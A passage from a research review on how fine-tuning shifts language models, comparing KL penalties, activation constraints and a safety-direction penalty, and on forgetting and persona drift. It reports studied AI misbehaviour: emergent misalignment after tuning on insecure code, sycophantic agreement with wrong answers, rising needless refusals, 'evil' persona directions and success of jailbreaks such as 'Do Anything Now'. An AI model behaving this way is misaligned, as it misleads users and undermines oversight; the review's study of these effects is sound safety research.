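The KL-penalised model also failed two harder versions with more symbols exchanged, again matching the starting model's scores exactly. LDIFS allowed learning but did not prevent misalignment, so this result does not support using it.

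The KL penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, not on whether the change is harmful. The starting model rarely writes insecure code or harmful advice, so the penalty discourages it from learning to do so. This reduces how much misalignment spreads to other questions, and it is also why bad answers in the trained domain fell by nearly half. The penalty also discourages harmless answers to which the starting model gives almost no probability, such as 6 for "2 + 3".

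In the earlier single-token calculation, the best new probability depends heavily on how likely the starting model found the token. With a KL weight of 0.1, it is above 0.999 if the starting probability was 0.1, but only about 0.69 if it was one in a million. With a weight of 0.5, these fall to 0.68 and 0.16. A weight of 0.1 should therefore have allowed some learning of the exchanged symbols. The score of zero suggests that the KL term was effectively stronger, perhaps because the code summed it over tokens.

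The Faroese result may still fit this account, even though the starting model scored zero there too. Each answer is an extract from the passage in the prompt, so the starting model may have given the right words a reasonable probability and failed only to reproduce the exact extract. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often a KL penalty would hinder real tasks.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a similar problem when the training data are harmful. A weak KL penalty failed to preserve the model's confidence in the tokens that matter for safety, while a strong one constrained every token and kept the model from learning the task. The paper instead applies a stronger penalty to the safety tokens and leaves the others mostly unconstrained.

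Steering failed under reinforcement learning. GRPO without a KL term raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on school maths from 66% to 91%, averaged over three seeds. With steering, accuracy stayed at 66% at strength 1 and fell to 38% at strength 5. SFT supplies the correct text, but in reinforcement learning the steered model has to produce it, so training has little to reinforce if steering makes correct answers rare. A KL penalty with weight 0.1 lowered the final accuracy only to 88%, though a weight of 1 lowered it to 61%. Kaczér and colleagues did not test LDIFS with reinforcement learning or on the 32B model.

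### Holding activations on selected prompts

A penalty computed on separate examples of good behaviour leaves the model freer to change on the task itself. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of using such examples. Their "representation constraint" penalises the mean squared difference between old and new activations on these examples, averaged over every hidden layer. The other methods were:

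- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the examples
- DPO on pairs of good and bad answers
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient on the examples
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, which restrict the directions of the weight update

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was tuned on harmful medical advice, along with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers meant to keep it behaving well elsewhere. Every method traded learning the bad advice against preserving good behavior elsewhere. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best tradeoffs, ahead of the representation constraint.

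In the other experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model was tuned to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model improved at maths but began to confirm wrong answers that it could otherwise have corrected. In the protective examples, the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. Both the representation constraint and the KL penalty looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best combination of maths skill and honesty. Results varied widely over six seeds, so this ranking is uncertain. Neither experiment showed an advantage for constraining activations rather than outputs on the same examples.

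Choosing the right examples is a serious difficulty for all these methods. Azarbal and colleagues found that sycophancy about greatest common divisors fell only when the corrections covered that subject, so a developer would need some idea of which behaviours training might damage. The choice of examples may also explain a conflict with Kaczér's results. Mixing in about 300 examples slightly worsened alignment in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, while 270 random chat examples removed nearly nine-tenths of the misalignment in Kaczér's runs. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more varied safety dataset. The two groups also used different thresholds, and Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80.

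*Safety Anchor* (2026) constrains only the final hidden state, on a fixed set of high-risk prompts. It stores the safety-trained model's states before fine-tuning and then penalises the squared distance from them, so it doesn't need to run the old model during training. If the unembedding matrix stays frozen, limiting changes to this state at the end of a prompt also limits changes to the model's prediction for the first token of the reply.

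### Holding one direction

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, restrained movement along one direction in each chosen layer. They paired 520 harmful prompts with both a fixed refusal and a compliant answer, and ran these texts through the starting model. The direction is the difference between the average activations at the last token. With S_ℓ as this direction at layer ℓ, scaled to length 1, and M as the set of chosen layers, the loss is

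L = L_SFT + γ · (1/|M|) Σ [(b_ℓ − a_ℓ) · S_ℓ]²

where the sum runs over the layers in M. Movement at right angles to S_ℓ adds nothing to the penalty.

To choose the layers, Zhu and colleagues first tuned a model without the penalty and compared its drift on 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on ordinary prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that training rearranged the model's representations of harmful prompts more than those of ordinary ones. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ratio was highest at layer 23, where it reached 2.27, with a CKA of 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on ordinary ones. In the 7B version, it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 across layers 15–19, the layers initially chosen for that model.

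The ratio is an imperfect guide, since it was also above 2 in some early layers where CKA had barely changed. The two sets of prompts differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so a comparison between two harmless sets would have been a useful control. CKA also ignores any shift shared by all prompts, which is one of the movements the penalty is meant to prevent.

Zhu and colleagues trained on 10,000 maths, code and reasoning examples with no harmful content, and computed the penalty on the same examples. In the table, "harmful answers" is the share of 300 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice safety test, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

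| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B after plain SFT | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B after SFT with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B before training | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B after plain SFT | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
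| 7B after SFT with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

The penalty returned both safety scores to about their original levels. Reasoning scores changed little, but small losses would be hard to detect with 448 GPQA questions and 30 problems in each AIME test.

In the 3B model, the first attempt penalised layers 20–26. This almost eliminated movement along the direction in those layers, but 18.7% of answers were still harmful. Average movement in the later layers was 3.0 units away from refusal, compared with 2.8 without the penalty. Safety recovered only when the penalty covered layers 19–32. In the 7B model, however, extending the penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 raised the share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%.

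The 3B model's recovery is less impressive on closer inspection. Of its 300 replies, 181 fell into repetitive reasoning loops, and 56 of these included some harmful content before the software cut them off. The judge did not see the reasoning and counted all 181 as refusals. Only 89 replies were ordinary refusals. The 7B model recovered by writing out its reasoning on fewer harmful prompts (18% instead of 60%). When it did write out its reasoning, its answers were about as likely to be harmful as before.

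In the 3B model, the share of harmful answers also varied erratically with the penalty's weight. It was 7.7% at a weight of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5 and 13.3% at 5. Each setting was run only once, so these swings suggest that much of the apparent recovery could be due to chance. Runs with a random direction in place of S_ℓ would help separate the effect of the safety direction from this variation.

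Zhu and colleagues report that movement along the refusal direction correlated with changes in harmfulness across prompts, at 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B model. They conclude that prompts pushed further from refusal became more harmful. But they define movement towards refusal as positive, so a positive correlation would normally mean that these prompts became less harmful. Their conclusion holds only if they also reversed the sign of the change in harmfulness.

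The penalty's effect carried over from reasoning examples to harmful prompts. In the chosen layers of the 7B model, average movement away from refusal on harmful prompts fell from 7.1 units to almost zero. It is unknown whether the penalty would help other models. Zhu and colleagues did not apply it to Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B because similar training had not increased harmful answers in those models.

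### Choosing what to hold

Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation 40 units, including 4 units along the direction that controls refusal. A penalty on the squared movement of the whole activation is 40² = 1,600, of which movement along the refusal direction contributes only 4² = 16, or 1%. Training can reduce this penalty mainly by limiting movement in other directions, which the new task may need. A penalty on the refusal direction alone is 16 and leaves other movement unrestricted, but it does not directly protect against other changes, such as a rise in sycophancy. Keeping whole activations close to their original values on selected prompts doesn't require a known direction, but the prompts must represent the behaviour at risk.

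| Restraint | What it preserved | What the model failed to learn | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations, on training data (LDIFS) | Recognition of other images in CLIP; almost no protection from emergent misalignment in Qwen | Very little in either case | It penalises useful and harmful movement alike, and the penalty in Qwen was probably too weak to test the idea |
| All activations, on selected prompts (representation constraint) | Some honesty in the maths experiment, with wide uncertainty | Part of the narrow medical task when protection was stronger | Protection may not extend to behaviours unlike those in the prompts |
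| One direction per layer (safety-direction penalty) | Low rates of harmful answers in two Qwen models | No clear loss on reasoning tests, but frequent loops on harmful prompts in the 3B model | Movement can continue in other layers, and the direction may not cover the behaviour that changes |

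## Drift and lost capability

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even closely related abilities can suffer. In runs by Nikolich and colleagues, SFT on maths solutions lowered accuracy on school maths from 94.0% to 87.6%. Nobody can test every ability a model had before training, so a measure of drift that predicted such losses would be useful.

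Output drift on the training task distinguishes reinforcement learning, which causes little forgetting, from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which causes more. It is much worse at predicting which of two SFT runs caused more forgetting. The evidence linking activation drift to forgetting is mixed. Nearly all of these results come from tuning on ordinary tasks rather than safety training.

### Forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task

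*RL's Razor* compared SFT with GRPO on three tasks for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. It also compared the two methods for training OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. It then tested the language models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval), and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

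The experimenters trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of accuracy on new and old tasks that SFT and GRPO could each reach. Comparing a single run of each would be unfair, because a model that learns more of the new task may forget more for that reason alone. Testing many settings also reduces the learning-rate problem that affected earlier comparisons of losses. Learning rates ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO.

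Models trained with GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. Models trained with SFT on maths lost a lot of old ability even for small gains. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old ability at first, then lost it rapidly as accuracy on the new task rose. For SFT on chemistry, the trade-off between new accuracy and old ability was much the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

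Forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each run forgot. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, compared with 96% in the small image network described earlier. *RL's Razor* attributes the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, though other causes of forgetting could contribute.

### SFT on the closest correct labels

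In the image task, the network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The pretraining labels were random digits of the right parity, so suppose the starting model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2 when shown an even digit. If SFT then labels every even digit "0", the resulting model is always right but no longer gives the other four correct answers, and its reverse KL from the starting model is log 5, or about 1.6. A model that kept all five labels at 0.2 would be just as accurate and have a reverse KL of zero.

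For each image, the experimenters calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting model's own distribution, then drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data generated by an RL-trained model also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between accuracy on old and new tasks. The SFT loss therefore does not have to cause much forgetting if the training answers are close to what the model would already give.

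The test is weaker evidence that KL itself is the cause. Labels close to the model's own predictions also produce smaller gradients, and probably smaller changes in weights and activations. Any of these could explain why the network retained more of its earlier learning. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that it does not explain how a large KL shift on the new task damages old abilities.

### Weights, activations and outputs as predictors

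The image experiment also compared forward KL with other predictors of forgetting. The table gives the share of its variation explained by a quadratic curve fitted to each predictor.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Straight-line distance between outputs | 56% |
| Weight change (three measures) | 34–58% |
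| Activation distance (two measures) | 52–55% |

Activation distance did poorly, but so did straight-line distance between the outputs, so the formula matters as well as the part of the model it is applied to. A label whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 has moved by 0.18, and one that falls from 0.2 to 0.0001 has moved by 0.20, but their contributions to forward KL are 0.46 and 1.52. Forward KL is large when the model almost never produces an answer it used to give, which is close to what forgetting means.

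The activation distances also included any movement that did not affect later layers, and the test had no measure, such as CKA, of how activations were arranged relative to one another. The relation between activation distance and forgetting differed between training objectives. Activation distance might therefore work better for comparing runs that share a loss than these pooled figures suggest, but it would be unreliable for comparing different losses.

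In a separate measurement on language models, drift and forgetting were at least associated. *RL's Razor* used CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour version of CKA, to compare activations on Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. But comparing two training methods can't show that, within either method, runs that drift more also forget more.

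### A weaker correlation in a second study

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser connection between KL and forgetting. They used three methods to train four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The methods were SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct; "Self-SFT" on correct answers that the starting model had generated before training; and GRPO.

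The table gives their results for the two smallest models. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is forward KL on the new task.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT loss | Self-SFT KL | SFT loss | SFT KL | GRPO loss | GRPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
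| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Across these 18 results, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52, so a straight line explains only 27% of the variation. The correlation is weak partly because the results mix tasks. KL is far larger on Countdown than on the other two tasks, perhaps because the estimate sums the divergence over long answers. Within a single training task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the others.

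However, the higher correlations depend mainly on the gap between GRPO and both kinds of SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six cases. Some of these differences are small, as with Llama on Countdown, and could be noise. The Qwen run with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points, more than the Llama run trained on instructions, which had a KL of 52.4.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect too much of KL on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the KL divergence on the old task:

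change in average score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the number of tokens in a response and D is the average KL per token. With scores from 0 to 1, 200 tokens and an average KL of 0.001 per token, the score can change by at most 0.32. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 1, which is the full range of scores, so it rules out nothing. KL measured only on the new task gives no such limit. A penalty on that KL can prevent forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

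### Rival explanations for reinforcement learning's advantage

Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. *RL's Razor* describes their explanation as learning from negative examples, which are wrong answers that training makes less likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues instead describe it as the effect of a particular way of estimating the advantage, the weight each response receives in training.

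*RL's Razor* compared four training losses on a chemistry task, and the results suggest that learning from wrong answers is not the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, which learns from them. SimPO, which learned from wrong answers in a fixed dataset, forgot about as much as SFT.

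Chen, Razin and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each reward with those of other responses. After training on instructions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE, 3.4 with GRPO and 27.8 with SFT. Training on the other two tasks caused no average loss with either reinforcement-learning method. But the model also learned less with REINFORCE, gaining 7.5 points on Countdown compared with 60.4 with GRPO, so some of the retention may reflect a smaller change in the model.

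They also ran GRPO without its KL penalty, and forgetting was about the same except in Llama models trained on instructions. This supports the earlier conclusion that the penalty was probably not the main reason the GRPO runs by Elcock and colleagues preserved behaviour.

Another proposal is that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. *RL's Razor* traced the apparently sparse updates to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. Training in a more precise format gave the same performance, but the updates were no longer sparse.

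That leaves on-policy data as the best-supported explanation. Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrate how it could protect old knowledge with a simulation in which a model is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT, which corresponds to minimising forward KL to the desired distribution, moved probability from the old curve to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning, which corresponds to minimising reverse KL, moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely alone. This protection is not guaranteed, because reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT when the model had only one curve, and even with two curves it began to forget when the new target was far away.

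An experiment on real models is more persuasive. Training on answers generated once from the starting model, as in Self-SFT, did not prevent forgetting. When fresh answers were generated at the start of each pass through the data, the model lost little or no performance on other tasks, and its accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to that of ordinary SFT. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes instead of two.

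### Choosing training data by predicted drift

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, predict output drift before training and use the prediction to choose examples. The developer supplies reference prompts for the abilities to protect. For a small weight change Δθ, forward KL on those prompts is approximately

D ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its weights. Suppose the sensitivity is 25 along one direction and 1 along another. Moving the weights by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.125 along the first direction and 0.005 along the second. Equal weight changes can thus have very unequal effects, which helps explain why weight distance predicted forgetting poorly in the image network.

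The method chooses examples whose combined effect should improve performance on the new task while keeping predicted drift within a set limit. Jung and colleagues tested it by tuning OLMo-2-7B models with LoRA. In one experiment, the model was trained on medical exam questions, and the reference prompts tested truthfulness and social bias. In another, it was trained on emotional conversations, and the reference prompts were school maths problems.

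Across runs, the rank correlation between predicted drift and measured KL on held-out reference data was 0.967 in the medical experiment and 0.670 in the emotional-support experiment. The approximation therefore worked, at least for these fairly light training runs.

Its connection with lost capability was less consistent. A larger budget correlated with more "reference drift" in the medical experiment (0.483) but less in the emotional-support one (−0.735). "Reference drift" probably means lost accuracy on the reference tests, since predicted drift tracked KL in both experiments. Greater output drift therefore seems to have accompanied better maths in the emotional-support experiment. This is possible because KL measures how much the outputs change, not whether they get better or worse.

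The benchmark scores fit this reading. With medical data, the truthfulness score fell by 3.8 points when *SAFE-DRIFT* chose the examples and by 6.9 when the choice was random, but medical accuracy also rose less with *SAFE-DRIFT*, by 1.5 points instead of 3.3. With emotional conversations, the school maths score rose by 8.4 points with *SAFE-DRIFT* and by 6.4 with random choice. Each figure is an average of three runs.

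### Activation similarity and performance

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, report a direct but weak link between activation drift and language-modelling ability. They continued next-token training of Llama-3-8B, a pretrained base model, on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. In some versions of the data, they replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with related words. They used CKA to compare the activations of 48 of the resulting models with those of the starting model.

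Models that diverged more had higher perplexity on held-out text, with a rank correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in rank. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse. The sign of the correlation is uncertain because the paper's appendix describes the companion correlation with training loss as using CKA similarity, which would reverse the stated conclusion. If the main text is right, the choice of training corpus could still explain part of the link. Models trained on scientific abstracts diverged most, and they may have done worse on news and YouTube comments because those texts are so different from abstracts.

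Models could drift less without learning less. Replacing verbs kept models closest to their starting representations, with a final-layer CKA of 0.810, and gave the best average accuracy on later classification tasks in six of eight settings. Replacing all three kinds of word lowered CKA to 0.743 without a consistent benefit.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a far stronger relationship in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Across 48 runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how well the model retained its ability to recognise other images without further training. The correlation for movement of the final image vectors was −0.92. The data could not distinguish either measure from plain weight change as a predictor of retention.

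CLIP recognises an image by comparing its final vector with the vectors of possible captions, so drift in that vector is almost the same as output drift. This makes CLIP an easier case than a language model. But the last layer does not explain everything, because CKA in the network's first four blocks still had a correlation of 0.92. The measures were also useful for choosing between runs. Among runs on satellite images with nearly equal accuracy on the new task, the model chosen by CKA retained 50.1% and the one chosen by vector movement retained 56.9%, compared with an expected 41.2% for a random choice.

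In other language-model results, more drift did not always mean more lost capability. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained models on a sequence of tasks. The method that moved activations on maths prompts the furthest, by 97% of their typical size, also reduced the loss on correct maths answers the most. Another method moved them less by direct distance but had the lowest CKA, 0.13, so which model had drifted more depended on the measure.

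Some drift may also be a normal part of learning a task's format. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured activations for people, places and other entities outside the training data. The average cosine distance from their starting values reached about 0.11 under SFT and settled near 0.05 under self-distillation, in which the model also learns from its own outputs. This smaller drift was not associated with forgetting, so treating all drift as damage would overstate the harm.

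### Erased knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can score low on a test after training because it has lost some knowledge or because it no longer uses it. After Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. This training is unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about conversation. The model may instead have started treating every request as a puzzle.

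Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of simpler symbols, which expand in turn until they reach the tokens that the model reads. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In one set of runs, pretraining used six expansions per symbol and fine-tuning used only three of them. The fine-tuning data did not mark the other three as wrong.

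The missing expansions' share of the models' generated text soon fell from about half to nearly zero. To test whether the models still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion in the input with a missing one of the same meaning and compared the final activations. The activations stayed almost identical long after the models had stopped writing the missing expansions. The models also still predicted the right next token when the earlier text contained missing expansions. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

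The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations deteriorated was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of behaviour to the data, which push consistently against the missing expansions, and the later damage to random noise that accumulates over many updates. If this holds more widely, a developer who halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps would get the same change in behaviour with about half the progress towards erasing the representations.

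Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the damage appear earlier. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation. It is unclear, however, how many steps an ordinary chat model could be fine-tuned for before its representations began to decay.

These results help explain why output drift and activation drift can give different indications of forgetting. A test score falls as soon as the model stops producing the right answer, and KL divergence can detect that change in output. Activations are more relevant to whether the model could recover the answer.

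Researchers can look for surviving knowledge in several ways. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a forgotten ability with a carefully chosen prompt, and other work that revived one with a little retraining. A retraining test needs a control, because the model might be learning the ability afresh. If the tuned model improves much faster than a similar model that never had the ability, some of the original knowledge has probably survived.

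A third method restores old activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) found middle-layer CKA of only 0.41 to 0.61 after models learned one task and then another. It then inserted activations saved before the second task into the later model and measured how much performance on the first task recovered. Such a recovery can show which layers matter, but not that the tuned model still has the knowledge, because the inserted activations contain the results of the old model's computation. Inserting all of them at the last layer would reproduce the old answers exactly if the unembedding matrix had not changed.

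### What safety training itself costs

Safety training is meant to stop a model from using some of its knowledge, but the knowledge can remain. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, still completed many harmful answers when experimenters supplied the opening words. How much useful ability models lose in this training is an open question.

The "alignment tax" is the abilities a model loses when developers train it to follow instructions and human preferences. Chen, Razin and colleagues trace the term to two 2022 studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one, researchers trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and in the other, they trained models to follow instructions. Neither study therefore isolates the loss caused by learning to refuse.

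Needless refusals are the best-measured side effect in the studies covered so far. They rose sharply in Llama-3.1-8B under all three training methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried. On a benchmark that scores refusals as wrong answers, this increase would look like lost knowledge, even if the model could still answer a reworded question. Reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately would help distinguish refusals from lost knowledge.

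The KL results may not apply to safety training. Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 99% of the time and a safety-trained one complies 1% of the time. The forward KL on that prompt, calculated over only those two outcomes, is about 4.5. The training is meant to produce this large divergence, which need not imply any loss of maths ability. Divergence on ordinary prompts would be more informative, in line with the limit derived in *RL Forgets!*.

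*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both trained instruction-tuned models on ordinary tasks. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests among its tests of existing abilities, so it measured safety lost to task tuning rather than capability lost to safety tuning. *SAFE-DRIFT* also taught ordinary skills, and Iyer and Shani used general text. To measure the cost of safety training, researchers could train copies of one base model to refuse, each with a different loss, match their refusal rates, and then compare maths, general knowledge and drift on harmless prompts.

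## Drift and changes of persona

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its abilities. For example, a model may keep its medical knowledge but become more flattering or start to give callous advice. Researchers look for such changes in both the model's answers and its activations, which can give different results. In one experiment on a reasoning model, the activations moved steadily towards harmful traits while the answers stayed the same.

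### Persona in answers and in activations

"Persona" has no agreed technical definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, treat a persona as a behavioural disposition and specify each one with a short description and a scoring guide. Their "evil" persona, for example, is a disposition to try to harm or manipulate people.

A trait questionnaire is the simplest test for a change of persona. Vennemeyer and colleagues used Dark Triad items from a set of evaluations that Anthropic published in 2022. The score is the average probability, across items, that the model gives the answer that fits the trait. A rising score can mislead because, on items with two possible answers, a model that guesses will score 0.5. A model that starts at 0.2 and only becomes less sure of its answers will therefore appear to grow more psychopathic.

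Open questions avoid this problem but need a judge. Studies of emergent misalignment usually count misaligned answers much as Kaczér and colleagues did. The rate of misaligned answers can depend on the prompt's format. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tuned a Qwen model on insecure code and found that 4.8% of its answers were misaligned with a plain-text prompt, but 2.1% with the model's own chat format.

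A change of persona appears in a model's activations as movement along a persona direction, which researchers measure by projecting the activations onto that direction. CKA would not detect this movement if it were the same on every prompt.

### Extracting a persona direction

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), introduced a procedure that later studies have adapted. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

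1. Write two opposing instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Have a judge score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail either test.
4. Average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers.
5. Subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

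Lambert notes that the whole extraction can run automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report the main results of *Persona Vectors*. The directions predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced, and could also be used to control them. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. The control result is stronger evidence than the prediction, because a movement that only predicts a trait could be a by-product of training. But it shows only that moving activations along the direction can change a model's answers, and fine-tuning might change them in another way too.

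Other studies extract their directions differently. Drake and Eberstadt contrasted misaligned and aligned answers from a model that was already misaligned. The trait monitor described below uses activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A direction from that position may partly represent the instruction to have a trait rather than the trait itself.

### Six objectives and a questionnaire

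Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the choice of training objective affects persona. They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on school maths, engineering, legal or cybersecurity questions. All runs used rank-16 LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and stopped after a fixed number of training tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. They did not record the models' activations.

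The table covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The persona results come from training on maths. Jailbreak success is an average over five kinds of jailbreak and all the token budgets.

| Objective | Dark Triad score at 400,000–800,000 tokens | Jailbreak success, maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Largest rise | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | Rise close to SFT's | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
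| DPO | Rise | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Smaller rise | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | No significant change | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | No significant change | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

At smaller budgets, most persona shifts were too small to distinguish from no change. Training on legal questions produced less drift than training on maths. Scores for toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness stayed broadly stable, so the maths training affected some traits without making the model worse overall.

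The jailbreak averages do not fit the study's summary, in which SFT and DPO are the most vulnerable objectives and the KL penalty limits vulnerability. On maths, SFT had the second-lowest jailbreak success rate and the KL penalty the highest, and their 95% intervals (7.3–9.7% and 9.9–13.1%) do not overlap. The graph that best supports the summary covers only "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted alter ego, so the KL penalty may have helped against that jailbreak and not against others. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues also state that the objectives were about equally vulnerable at small budgets and that the penalty helped at larger ones. If that were true of all five jailbreaks, the penalty's average could hardly be three points worse than SFT's. On the other three subjects, the objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, with margins of error of 1.7 to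 1.9 points, so the averages do not establish a ranking.

ORPO's low vulnerability also came with weaker maths performance. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the maths problems and followed 8.7% of jailbreaks. With inoculation prompting, the model solved 73.5% and followed 9.3%, so a developer who chose ORPO instead would give up 13.5 points of maths accuracy for a 0.6-point reduction in jailbreak success.

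### Did ORPO anchor the persona?

The persona results are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis that ORPO's SFT term acts as an anchor. SFT uses only this term, and it produced the most persona drift.

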